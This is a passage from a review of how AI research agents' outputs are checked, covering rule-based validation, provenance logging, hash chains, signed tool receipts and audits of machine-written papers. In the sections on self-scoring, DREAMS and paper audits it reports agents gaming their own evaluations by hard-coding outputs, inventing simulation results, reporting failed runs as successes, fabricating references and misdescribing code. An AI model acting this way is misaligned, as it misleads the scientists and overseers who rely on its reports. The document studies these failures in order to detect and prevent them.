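Some fields have enough consistency conditions to test a claim rigorously even when no proof is available. *DualityCert* (2026) checks claims that two different theories of particles describe the same physics at low energies. No proof assistant has a formal version of the best-known claim of this kind, Seiberg duality, so the program runs calculations that physicists accept as evidence, such as checking whether certain quantities match in both theories. Chemistry and biology seldom offer so many independent conditions. Ding and colleagues observe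 that simulators and conservation laws work best when the target is an equation or a number, and that the systems they surveyed rarely check an agent's interpretation of a spectrum.

### A yeast laboratory built on logic

Rules can shape a hypothesis before anyone tests it. Ross King's robot Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Adam looked for known yeast enzymes whose genes nobody had identified, and inferred which genes might encode them. A later system, AI-Descartes, published in 2023 by a team including IBM researchers, fitted formulas to data and used a theorem prover to test whether they followed from stated axioms.

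Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, combined this tradition with language models at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They stored about 60,000 facts about yeast in a logical database, then searched it for patterns using a method called inductive logic programming and found 735 rules. They linked these rules to measurements of amino acids in thousands of yeast strains and obtained 1,933 hypotheses.

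One rule describes yeast strains that tolerate lithium poorly, and the measurements linked it to low levels of the amino acid arginine. If low arginine is the reason, adding arginine should help the yeast survive lithium, which an experiment could test.

GPT-4o wrote several plans for each test, and a second agent picked the best. A third agent turned that plan into a structured file, which the system checked against the hypothesis and the laboratory's constraints. If the file failed, the system allowed up to three new attempts. Each plan included a control compound that the statistical model did not link to the effect. A person reviewed every plan for safety before robots grew the yeast and measured the results.

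The logical scaffold ensured that each hypothesis came from recorded data and led to a test that the robots could run. It could not ensure that the hypothesis was true. The team evaluated nine, one of them with data it already had, and three correctly predicted how the added compound would affect the yeast's resistance to stress:

- Arginine made caffeine more harmful.
- Glutamate made spermine, a compound found in living cells, more harmful.
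- Aminoadipate partly protected the yeast from formic acid.

In all three cases the control compound did not produce the same effect, which makes a general response to extra nutrients a less likely explanation. The other six predictions failed. For example, arginine did not help yeast survive lithium, and lysine protected yeast from concentrated sugar although the hypothesis predicted harm.

The evidence for the proposed explanations is even weaker. Each hypothesis assumed that the added compound would build up inside the cells and thereby change their resistance. Only the caffeine experiment confirmed both parts. Glutamate made spermine more harmful, but glutamate levels in the cells did not clearly rise, so Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that a substance the cells make from it is responsible. A system that recorded only "hypothesis confirmed" would not show whether an experiment supported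 the explanation or only the predicted effect.

The university's September 2026 announcement, by Wik, reports no new experiments. In it, Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, says the system "actively generates new scientific knowledge". Tiukova and King also say that such systems will, for now, augment scientists rather than replace them. King considers people essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. The announcement does not mention that six of the nine predictions failed. The failures were still useful because the database keeps them. The team checked the ninth hypothesis against stored results and gave it a lower priority without running a new experiment.

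### Three levels of validity

Bai and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a workflow can be valid.

| Level | Question | Furnace example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Do the data have the required form? | The plan gives the temperature as a number in °C | A schema |
| Procedural | Can someone check what ran against the protocol? | The log shows a firing at 900 °C, then a scan | A record of the run |
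| Scientific | Do the evidence and its interpretation answer the question? | Temperature, not a new batch of powder, raised the yield | Experiments and knowledge of the field |

Rules can fully check an agent's work at the structural level and much of it at the procedural level, if the record is accurate. At the scientific level, they can mostly only rule claims out, as the mass and charge checks do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* makes the same point about software checks, which can show that an analysis ran but not that the study design was appropriate.

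El Agente Gráfico's work can pass checks at one level and still leave a claim at another level unproven. A user asked it to use molecular vibrations to explain why a thiol, a sulphur-containing relative of alcohol, does not smell like ethanol. It calculated the vibrations of both molecules, and its checks confirmed that each structure was stable. The vibrations differ, which is relevant to a disputed theory that the nose detects them, but as Bai and colleagues say, the calculation doesn't show that smell works this way.

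A well-chosen rule can still catch a scientific error in correctly formatted data. Bai and colleagues had two agents, El Agente Gráfico and Claude Code, each write a program to compare the surface areas that papers reported for porous crystals with values calculated from the crystals' structure files. While working on five papers, El Agente Gráfico noticed that two files had swapped contents and added a rule that each file must match the material in its paper. When applied unchanged to three new papers, the rule caught another mix-up that Claude Code missed. Every wrong file was correctly formatted and would have produced a surface area for the wrong material.

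### Missing rules and wrong translations

El Agente Gráfico wrote that rule only after the error had appeared. Most rule sets grow this way, so they rarely cover failures that nobody has seen yet. Suppose the furnace's registry lists the maximum temperature but not the fastest safe heating rate. A recipe that heats the ceramic tube quickly enough to crack it would pass, because BioProAgent's product formula has no term for a limit that isn't in the registry.

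An empty plan can pass under the same logic. "Every firing stays below 1,100 °C" is true of a plan with no firings. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which studies automatic checks on agents' work, counted 47 cases in which a check passed because the thing it was supposed to inspect was gone. In another 14, the file had lost its content but passed because the check covered only its structure, which was intact. A results table with the right headings and no measurements would pass such a check.

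To prevent this, a rule must also require that the firing or the measurement exists. *Bounded Loops* recommends refusing by default anything the software cannot check, and testing the rules with errors that the rules' author did not write. The second recommendation applies to the eight planted-fault cases in MADS-CPS and the 30 planted errors in BioProAgent, because a high score on faults the designers chose may not carry over to faults they never considered.

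A complete set of rules can still fail if the language model translates the request wrongly. In a test with El Agente Gráfico, GPT-4.1 often built cycloalkenes when the exercise asked for cycloalkanes. Both are real families of ring molecules, so the wrong ones could pass the charge and spin checks. Newer GPT-5 models did not make this mistake. At Chalmers, the language models sometimes reversed the direction of an effect when a hypothesis combined several conditions. "Arginine raises resistance" and "arginine lowers resistance" are equally valid as logic, so a program that checks only the translated version can't determine which one matches the original hypothesis.

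BioProAgent's repairs carry a similar risk. When the code referred to a container called "new_plate" that wasn't in the registry, the system replaced it with "plate_1". The rule engine can confirm that plate_1 exists, but not that it holds the right samples.

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) handles translation by separating assumptions from reasoning. A language model writes down the assumptions behind a scientific argument, including experimental results and known theory, and a person reviews them. The proof assistant Lean then checks everything derived from them. The reviewer doesn't have to check every step, but a false assumption they accept can still lead to a false conclusion with a valid proof. If they wrongly accept that the X-ray percentage covers the whole sample, Lean will accept Claim A's 62%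 as the share of the whole powder, including the glass.

### When the result is right and the rule is wrong

A rule can also reject a true result if it states a valid law too strictly. For example, a charge-balance program that allows each element only one charge would reject magnetite, a common iron ore with the formula Fe₃O₄. The total charge should be zero, but it is +1 if every iron atom has a charge of +3, and −2 if every one has +2. Magnetite contains both kinds of iron, with two +3 atoms for every +2 atom, so its charges do balance.

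Sometimes an accepted rule is wrong. In 1982 Dan Shechtman recorded a diffraction pattern from an aluminium–manganese alloy. The pattern had a tenfold symmetry that, according to the textbooks, no crystal could have. Many colleagues dismissed the result, but Shechtman won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering these materials, now called quasicrystals. An autonomous laboratory with the textbook rule as a hard constraint would have discarded the pattern as an error.

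Discarding a report that breaks a rule is usually right. Suppose that out of 1,000 reports, 50 break a rule because of a mistake and one breaks it because the rule is wrong. Then 98% of the violations come from mistakes, but a laboratory that discards all 51 reports loses what may be its most important result.

A laboratory can treat plans and conclusions differently. Wrongly blocking a plan delays the work, while wrongly allowing one may destroy a furnace, so a hard constraint makes sense for plans. A surprising conclusion does no damage while it is being checked, so the software can withhold it from the report, keep the data and request another measurement, preferably on a different instrument. A conclusion that violates the conservation of mass needs much stronger evidence than one that violates a rule of thumb about which structures are likely.

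CARTOGRAPH, the system in Shah and Kartik's *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026), responds in a related way. It fits its candidate models and examines the remaining errors, and if these suggest that none of the models is adequate, it selects none. In the furnace laboratory, the agent would respond to unexplained diffraction peaks by reporting that nothing on its list fits, instead of naming the closest match.

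*Bounded Loops* found that authors document where their checks are too permissive but do not notice where they are too strict. Planted errors cannot reveal overly strict rules, because a rule that rejects everything catches every error. To find such rules, a laboratory would also have to run its rules on correct but unusual results, such as the formula of magnetite or Shechtman's diffraction pattern, and count how many they reject.

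## How is an agent's run recorded so that a result can be traced?

A program can apply rules to a finished run only if it has an accurate record of that run. For example, to confirm that the 62% in Claim A belongs to the right sample, the program needs a record of which powder the diffractometer scanned and which file the fitting software read. Such a record is called the result's provenance.

Experiment trackers, which predate AI agents, store the settings, code version, software environment and scores of each run. Ding and colleagues point out that when an agent carries out the run, an auditor has to check whether the agent's report matches the tracker. This is much easier if the record links each reported result to the steps that produced it.

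### Entities, activities and agents

The usual vocabulary for these links is PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV uses three classes to describe any process. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a powder. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a scan. An agent is any person, organisation or program responsible for an activity, so the term covers the chemist and the diffractometer's control software as well as the AI agent.

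Suppose the best sample in Claim A is number 17. The chain behind the claim then has four activities.

| Activity | What it used | What it generated | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | Weighed ingredients, recipe 17 | Powder sample 17 | Furnace software |
| Scan | Powder sample 17 | Diffraction file | Diffractometer software |
| Fit | Diffraction file, list of candidate structures | The figure of 62% | Fitting software |
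| Writing | The figure of 62% | The sentence in the report | AI agent |

PROV's links run from the later item to the earlier one. A "wasGeneratedBy" link connects the sentence to the writing step, and a "used" link connects the writing step to the 62%. The same two links connect the 62% to the fit and the fit to the diffraction file, and the chain continues back to the powder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes three more links. "wasDerivedFrom" connects one entity directly to another, such as the 62% to the diffraction file. "wasAssociatedWith" connects the writing step to the AI agent, and "actedOnBehalfOf" connects the AI agent to the chemist who set its goal.

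Following the chain can catch an error that a search for the number would miss. If the 62% came from sample 12, a search would still find it in the agent's files, but the chain would lead from the sentence to the wrong powder. This works only if the record links the sentence to one particular number. If the writing step used a table of all 40 results, the chain leads back to all 40 powders.

*TRACEs* (2026) shows such a search on a genetics workflow in which every data file carries its own provenance. When the outputs differed, the links led back to differences in the original DNA read files. These differences had passed through all seven later items in the chain.

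These graphs can become very large. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that dozens of tool calls and searches over thousands of documents produce a graph that is hard to query. It suggests keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. Different tools also often record provenance in incompatible ways, according to *ProvCards* (2026).

### What PROV-AGENT adds

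The table above shows the writing step as a single activity, but finding out why the agent wrote what it did requires the prompt, the model and the response. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to include all three. Some agent frameworks already log prompts and responses, but usually separately from the rest of the workflow, so nobody can trace how a response affected later steps.

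PROV-AGENT treats the AI agent as a type of PROV agent and adds two activities, the tool run and the model call. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model, and generates a response. A "wasInformedBy" link connects a tool run to the model calls it relied on. The same graph also records ordinary tasks such as simulations, where they ran and how much computing power they used.

Souza and colleagues built the system on Flowcept, open-source provenance software from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A programmer adds one line, called a decorator, above the code for a tool. Flowcept then records the inputs and outputs each time the tool runs and links them to the agent. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response, along with the model's name, its provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.

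The programmer therefore decides what goes into the log, not the AI agent. A tool without the decorator can be missing from the record unless Flowcept also monitors the files or databases that the tool uses. The first version stores only the agent's name and identifier, although the PROV-AGENT model can also hold details such as the versions of the agent's tools.

### Tracing a faulty decision through a metal print

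Souza and colleagues illustrate PROV-AGENT with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge, which builds a part layer by layer. Sensors measure each layer, and a physics model on a supercomputer predicts what several possible settings for the next layer would do. Another program scores the predictions, and an agent that calls GPT-4o picks an option using the scores and its own earlier decisions.

Suppose the agent makes a bad decision at layer 2. An engineer can trace it backward in four steps:

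1. From the decision to the tool run that generated it.
2. From the tool run to the model call, with its exact prompt and response.
3. From the tool run to its other inputs, which are the scores, the predicted results and the decision for layer 1.
4. From the scores and predictions to the physics model, the sensor readings for layer 2 and the original set-up of the experiment.

If the prompt contained correct scores but the response contained the worst option, the error arose in the language model. If a bad option had the best scores, the engineer has to look for the error earlier, in the scoring program, the physics model or the sensors.

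The engineer can also trace the decision at layer 2 forward. Each layer's decision is an input to the next, so in a part with 1,000 layers, the search returns all 998 later decisions. These are the decisions to inspect, though many of them may be fine. At layer 3, for instance, the agent might have chosen the same setting whatever had happened at layer 2.

The paper demonstrates PROV-AGENT with five example queries on a workflow that mimics the planned one. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still unfinished. Souza and colleagues planted no errors and reported no detection rate. Their hallucination example starts after someone has noticed the error, so the system helps explain a suspicious decision but doesn't identify which decisions are suspicious.

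### Can another agent search the record?

Few scientists will write database queries to search such a graph, so the Oak Ridge group built an agent that answers questions about it in plain language. The language model receives a summary of the record's contents and writes a query, which conventional software runs. In *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 20 questions about a small mathematical workflow.

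GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 did best. With GPT as the judge, both scored 0.97 out of 1, and with Claude as the judge they scored 0.91 and 0.94. The scores depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4 scored 0.06 with a basic prompt but 0.92 with one that included worked examples and guidelines, such as which field to use for start times.

The group then tried the agent on a real calculation of ethanol's bond energies, run on the Frontier supercomputer. Eight of its ten answers were correct or partly correct. One partly correct answer had the right number in the wrong unit, which understated the energy by a factor of about four. One wrong answer gave ethanol 81 atoms instead of nine, because the agent had added up the atoms of every molecule and fragment in the table.

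Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the test covered only recent tasks stored in a single table. Souza and colleagues left tracing causes through many steps, as in the metal print, to future work. Even in this test, questions about how data moved between steps were among those the models most often got wrong.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a record helps catch errors. The team took 50 claims from each of three research agents and gave auditors built on GPT-5.6-Sol access to the agents' records. The auditors still missed some errors. In one example from an ordinary coding agent, they found inflated scores for rare categories in only seven of nine cases. The paper concludes that a record is not enough if the relevant evidence is hard to find or to tell apart from similar entries.

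### Recording why the run took one path

PROV-AGENT is designed for models that receive prompts, but a surrogate model such as a Gaussian process is used to choose experiments without a prompt. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, argues that decision provenance, the record of why a workflow took a particular path, should cover these models too. The record should include the model's version, exact input and settings, its uncertainty, the rule that turned its output into a choice, and the action that followed.

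In the furnace example, the agent chose 850 °C after a single reading at 800 °C. A reader couldn't tell why from a log of the two firings alone. A decision record would also contain the model's length scale, the expected improvement for each candidate temperature and the rule that the agent picks the highest. If someone later found that the length scale was wrong, they could recalculate the expected improvements and see whether the agent should have chosen another temperature.

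The record should also include people's decisions. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) calls for a record of who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each action, with links to the supporting evidence. In the Toronto dye experiment, a record of only the approval screen would have missed the direct edit that raised the limit on injections.

### Logged, inferred and declared links

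A provenance graph may show every link as the same kind of arrow, even though some links have much better evidence than others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, classifies links by their origin.

| Origin | Where the link comes from | Furnace example |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | The software running the step records it | The fit read the diffraction file of sample 17 |
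| Inferred | A person or program works it out afterwards | The result for sample 17 led the agent to choose 900 °C |
| Declared | The agent asserts it | "The database search supports the claim that the phase is new" |

A log can show that the result for sample 17 was in the agent's prompt, but not that it affected the agent's choice. To find out, someone has to replay the step with and without the result and compare the choices. Because a language model's answers vary, this takes several replays of each version. If the agent chooses 900 °C in nine out of ten replays either way, the result probably made little difference.

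*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) applies this idea to biomedical agents. The researchers trace real numerical errors from graphics processor output into the agent's literature search. They then restore the correct values at the saved step and test whether the agent goes back to reading and citing the papers it would have used without the errors.

*AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs provenance from raw logs alone after a run and compares several runs in a joint graph. This is useful when nobody added recording code in advance, but the links are inferred, and one step can follow another without depending on it.

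An agent's explanation of its own decision is a declared link, even if the software logs every word. At layer 2 of the metal print, the stored response shows what reason GPT-4o gave for its choice, but not whether that reason determined it. Wang and colleagues note that a model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

More detailed logging therefore cannot replace the missing evidence. For an agent that someone must later audit, the survey recommends logging each step and putting the remaining effort into replays and human judgements of whether the evidence supports the claims. Replays and human judgements address separate questions, because a false reading can influence a decision without justifying it. The survey also found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance, so it is hard to compare how well systems trace errors.

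### Watching the folder instead of asking the agent

An agent that controls its own record can make its results look better than they are. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, agents that scored their own work tested it on favourable parts of the data or wrote the desired outputs into the code. In response, the researchers had one separate agent score the results on unseen data and another check each claimed gain against the record of the run.

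K-Dense BYOK, an open-source research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer, keeps a log of each run and gives the agent no tool that can write to it. For every action, the software records the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files the action read and wrote. It also calculates a hash for each file, which is a short code that changes if even one character in the file changes.

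Some tools record the name of the file they edit, so the software can easily link the tool's action to the file. A command that runs an analysis script does not, so the software compares the project folder before and after the command. For example, after the agent runs the script that fits the diffraction pattern, the scan file has the same fingerprint, the results table has a new one, and a figure has appeared. The software links the command to the table and the figure. If another command running at the same time could have made the changes, the software labels the links as inferred.

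Fingerprints also reveal outdated results. Suppose the agent writes a notebook entry about a figure that shows 62% target phase, then fixes a bug and redraws the figure, which now shows 55%. The entry still cites the same file name, so a reader could assume it describes the new figure. K-Dense BYOK flags the citation because it is older than the latest version of the file.

The comparison misses a rewritten file if its size and modification time stay the same, and it doesn't fingerprint files larger than 512 megabytes. The log doesn't yet include software library versions or random seeds, which someone may need to reproduce a result. It also omits steps that run on remote computers, so if the fitting software ran on a remote cluster, the chain behind Claim A would be missing the fitting step.

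### A hash chain with three entries

A file's fingerprint is no help if someone can change both the file and the log entry that contains the fingerprint. A hash chain makes changes to the log itself visible. Each entry gets a hash that the software calculates from the entry and the hash before it:

h_t = H(entry_t, h_(t−1))

*SecLaaS* (2013) used this formula to preserve the order of entries in cloud-computing logs. A toy version of H multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts with a previous hash of 0. Suppose the fit for sample 17 gave 52%, and someone later changes the logged value to 62%.

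| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Correct hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of the sample scanned | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2. Fitted percentage | 52 | 28 | 38 |
| 3. Number of the next sample scanned | 18 | 7 | 10 |

The second hash is the remainder of 10 × 17 + 52 = 222, which is 28. If someone changes the 52 to 62, the remainder becomes 38, which doesn't match the stored 28. If they also replace the stored 28 with 38, the third hash should be 10, but the stored value is still 7. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

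Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also replace the 7 with 10, which makes the chain consistent again. Deleting the third entry also leaves a valid but shorter chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genome design, explains that detecting such changes requires someone else to hold a copy of the last hash and the number of entries. In the example, a colleague who had written down "three entries, last hash 7" would notice either change.

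That colleague should be independent of any dispute over the result. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that a log held by a cloud provider is not independent if the provider is a party to the dispute, and anchors its own records on a blockchain instead. Few agent systems seem to have such safeguards. Wang and colleagues found no reports of signed or tamper-evident records in the provenance systems they compared, which included PROV-AGENT.

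A hash chain cannot replace a signed receipt because it also protects false entries, such as an agent's record of a scan that never took place.

### What a complete record leaves open

With a complete and unaltered record, a reader of Claim A could confirm that the diffractometer scanned sample 17, that the fitting software then read that scan, and that the result was 62%. The record would look the same even if the diffractometer overstated the target phase by 5 points or the powder contained glass.

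Even the calculation can go wrong without leaving a sign in the log, as with the processor errors in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*. That paper uses the record to choose which calculations to repeat on trusted hardware, based on how close the agent's decision was. A tiny numerical error could reverse the order of two candidates that score 0.81 and 0.80, so repeating that calculation is more useful than repeating one with scores of 0.81 and 0.30.

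For Claim B, the record would include the other 39 recipe changes, but it would not show whether temperature caused the higher yield. For Claim C, it would show which database the agent searched, but not whether that database is complete.

A step that nobody logged is the hardest omission to notice. For example, a technician might refill the powder hopper by hand before the runs at 900 °C, when the log has no field for the batch number. Every firing in the graph still "used" precursor powder, so no link is missing and no query can reveal the change of batch. Scanning a barcode at each refill would fix this, but a laboratory is unlikely to require it until someone suspects that the batch matters.

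## How are claims labelled by the evidence behind them, and how are the labels checked?

A complete record of the furnace run would contain the scan behind Claim A, the yields behind Claim B and the database search behind Claim C. But all three claims look equally certain in the report, although the agent measured one, inferred another and based the third on a search that found nothing. Epistemic provenance labels each claim as observed, inferred, taken from a source, based on finding nothing, or unsupported. The label determines what to check. For example, an observation has to match a tool's output, and an inference has to follow from its premises.

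### Six labels from Indian philosophy

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a program that labels and checks the claims of AI assistants. Most of its six labels come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy whose theory of knowledge dates from about the second century. Nyāya recognises four sources of knowledge: perception, inference, comparison and testimony. Later thinkers, notably Kumārila Bhaṭṭa, added absence, as when someone looks around a room and learns that it contains no jug. The sixth label is for claims with no evidence.

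| Label | Sanskrit term | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | pratyakṣa | "Alice sent you three emails" | The claim matches a tool's output |
| Inferred | anumāna | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | The emails behind the inference exist |
| Comparison | upamāna | "This project resembles the last one" | The comparison is valid |
| Testimony | śabda | "Reuters expects interest rates to rise" | The assistant fetched a Reuters page |
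| Absence | abhāva | "No emails matched your search" | The search returned nothing |
| Ungrounded | (none) | A claim from the model's memory | None, so the program flags it |

The comparison label is the least developed. The step-by-step protocol has no procedure for checking comparisons, and none of the errors in the benchmark test them.

The language model labels its own claims. Every prompt includes an instruction to list these claims after the answer, each with a label and the number of the tool call that supports it. Claude followed the instruction about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open models 85%. If the list is missing, NabaOS treats the whole answer as ungrounded.

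### What a receipt contains

To check the labels, NabaOS needs a record of tool calls that the model cannot alter. The model can only request a call. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, runs the tool and stores a receipt with these fields:

- a receipt number and the tool's name
- hashes of the tool's input and raw output
- the number of results
- key facts from the output, such as names, prices or dates
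- the time and duration of the call
- a signature

The runtime calculates the signature from five of these fields and a secret key:

signature = HMAC(receipt number, tool name, input hash, output hash, time; secret key)

An HMAC is a hash that nobody can calculate without the key. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt number but never the key. If the model reports a scan that never took place and invents a receipt number, the runtime will find no such receipt.

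The signature formula leaves out the number of results and the key facts. Basu writes that changing the number of results invalidates the signature, but under this formula it would not. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change three results to zero, and only a comparison with the saved raw output would reveal it. HMAC also uses the same key for signing and checking, so an outside auditor who can check receipts can also forge them. A public-key signature would work better for published results, because anyone can check it but only the holder of the private key can create it.

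A zero-knowledge proof, the alternative in the paper's title, can show that a particular model ran correctly and produced a particular answer, but the model may still have made that answer up. Such a proof takes minutes per question, while NabaOS adds less than 15 milliseconds.

### The labels on the furnace report

Claim A is an observation, so NabaOS would look up the receipt from the fitting software, check its signature and confirm that its key facts include 62%. If those facts also include the sample number, NabaOS can catch a figure that belongs to a different sample.

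In claim B, the p-value of 0.03 counts as observed because a statistics program produced it, but the statement that temperature raised the yield is an inference. NabaOS would confirm that the yields at 800 and 900 °C exist, but it would not test whether a new batch of powder explains the difference between them.

Claim C is based on finding no match in the database, so the check tests whether the search returned zero results. Suppose the agent searched for one exact formula, but the database lists the same phase with a slightly different composition. The receipt correctly records zero results, and the claim passes although it is false. A reader can't tell from the receipt how narrow the search was, because it contains only a hash of the search terms.

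An empty search result is stronger evidence that a phase is absent from the database when the search finds more of the phases that are there. Suppose half of the phases the agent looks up are in the database. If the search finds 95% of those, a phase with an empty result has a 5% chance of being in the database. If it finds only 60%, the chance is 29%. A laboratory could measure how often the search finds such phases by testing it on ones it knows the database contains.

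NabaOS's absence check applies only to claims from absence, such as "this database contains no match." It does not check the inference that the phase is new, which could be wrong even after a perfect search because the search covers only one database.

### How many alarms would be right?

The NabaOS benchmark consists of 1,800 synthetic answers from a personal assistant, in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 have no errors and 1,200 contain a planted error, 200 for each of six error types.

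| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| A false claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source the assistant never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS's headline detection rate is 91%, but its rates for the six types, which are equally common, average 87%. Its rates for the four languages cover the same 1,200 answers but average 91%, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right. Even 87% is well above the 68% achieved by the best alternative tested, a classifier that looks for signs of fabrication in the text. NabaOS also raised false alarms on 4% of the error-free answers, compared with 10% for the classifier.

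The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how common errors are. In the benchmark, two-thirds of the answers contain an error, so about 98% of alarms are right. Errors should be much rarer in a working laboratory. If 50 of 1,000 claims were false, and NabaOS detected 87% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 4% of the true ones, only about 53% of its alarms would be right.

| | False claims | True claims |
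|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 44 | 38 |
| No alarm | 6 | 912 |

Only 54% of the alarms are correct, and this would fall to 18% if just 10 of the 1,000 claims were false. Of the 918 claims without an alarm, only 6 (0.7%) are false.

However, the benchmark's 4% false-alarm rate is per answer, not per claim. If each answer contained five claims that were equally and independently likely to set off a false alarm, the rate per claim would be about 0.8%. There would then be 8 false alarms instead of 38, and 85% of alarms would be right. A laboratory would need to measure the rate per claim on its own reports.

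Basu also lists errors that NabaOS is not designed to catch. A tool that returns wrong data still produces a valid receipt, so if a diffractometer overstated the target phase by 5 points, the result would pass. The program doesn't check whether the reasoning from the evidence is valid. If a model labels its inferences as observations, some of them can also pass, although the receipts would still expose invented tool calls and wrong counts.

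### An agent that invented simulation results

Scientific agents make similar errors. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes DREAMS, an agent that runs materials simulations. Without safeguards, an early version failed in five recurring ways:

- It reported a final result that no simulation had produced.
- It invented values for later steps to use.
- It did calculations itself instead of using a tool.
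- It reported success when the tool had reported failure.
- It reused results that were no longer valid.

The team added a guard that controls where numbers may come from. Before each tool call, the agent must explain every setting and say which study the call belongs to. Only tool calls can create stored results, each of which gets a unique reference. People mark the settings that affect the answer most, and the agent must link each one to an earlier result. Ordinary code then checks that the earlier result exists and the values match. A supervisor also decides in advance which results the report must include, so the agent can't leave out an inconvenient one.

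A number can have a valid reference and still lack supporting evidence. The agent could enter an invented 62 into a calculator, which would return 62 with a valid reference. It could also cite a real result that is irrelevant to the setting it is choosing. For example, these simulations have separate precision settings called the energy cutoff and the k-point grid, and a test of one does not justify a value for the other. A second language model therefore checks whether each source is appropriate for its use. In one run, this check accounted for about 10% of the tokens used.

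The team tested five models as the judge on 62 legitimate cases and 83 carefully written fakes. Claude Fable 5 approved three fakes and flagged one legitimate case, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved one fake and flagged ten legitimate cases. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 claims were fake, Fable 5 would catch about 48 of them and raise about 15 false alarms, while Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 49 and raise about 153.

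These rates are rough, especially the one based on a single false alarm. The team also tuned the judge's rules on the same cases, so the judge may do worse on new fakes. The University of Michigan says the guard is still in development and is not part of the published DREAMS paper.

### Tracing the claims in machine-written papers

DREAMS mainly checks numbers, but a paper also makes claims about its methods and other people's work. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard, Chain-of-Evidence, that covers four types of claim.

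| Type of claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Citation | The cited work exists and its content fits the description |
| Numerical | The number appears in a recorded output |
| Methodological | The code does what the paper describes |
| Conclusion | The claim follows from other supported claims |

The Google team built ScientistOne to meet this standard and compared it with four other research agents. Each agent wrote 15 papers on problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between clouds. The audit re-ran the code, looked up every reference and used language models to compare the code with the task's rules and the paper's description.

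| Agent | Scores that matched a re-run | Papers whose code broke the rules | Invented references | Papers that described their code correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
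| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

ScientistOne had the best or joint-best result on every check, while the other four agents did well on some checks and badly on others. DeepScientist's scores were nearly all reproducible, but it invented a fifth of its references because it wrote them from the model's memory. ScientistOne takes every reference from a scholarly database search. AI Scientist-v2 had no invented references, but four of its seven wrong scores came from a different experiment in the same run. In one case, the chosen program scored 22.79 and the paper reported 25.39. AI Scientist-v2's figures for broken rules and code descriptions are less informative, because Meng and colleagues attribute many of those failures to a poor fit between the agent and the benchmark.

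While writing, ScientistOne links each sentence that contains a number to a line in the experiment log. A program matched 627 of 639 numerical claims to their log lines, and most of the other 12 were not results, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". But the program accepts differences of up to 5%, so a reported 62% would match logged values from about 59% to 65%.

ScientistOne's verifier is weaker on claims made in words. One paper described a search guided by a language model, but its code used a fixed routing method with no language model. Other papers contained exaggerations such as "near-optimal" that the verifier did not fully catch. None of the four audit checks directly tests whether a conclusion follows from its evidence. The same team wrote the standard, built the winning agent and ran the audit.

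In *Beyond the Text*, a separate team (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) manually compared 96 reports by another research agent, AutoSOTA, with their code. They left out 92 others, mostly because datasets or trained models were unavailable. In 28 of the 96, the code did not match the report or had a flaw such as letting test data leak into training. Eight of these still reproduced their reported numbers. For instance, one report credited an improvement to a technique that the code did not use, so re-running the code would confirm the number but not the explanation.

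*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) uses the term "claim drift" for an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and its evidence. In its example, a planned addition to a model becomes a replacement during coding, so the score is genuine but comes from a different test than the one planned.

Shen and colleagues also built an automatic auditor, ReAgent, whose overall verdict was right for 71% of the reports. It flagged 23 of the 28 reports with faulty code, but its reported accuracy implies that it also flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. Only 59% of the flagged reports had faulty code, even though such faults were common, affecting nearly three in ten reports.

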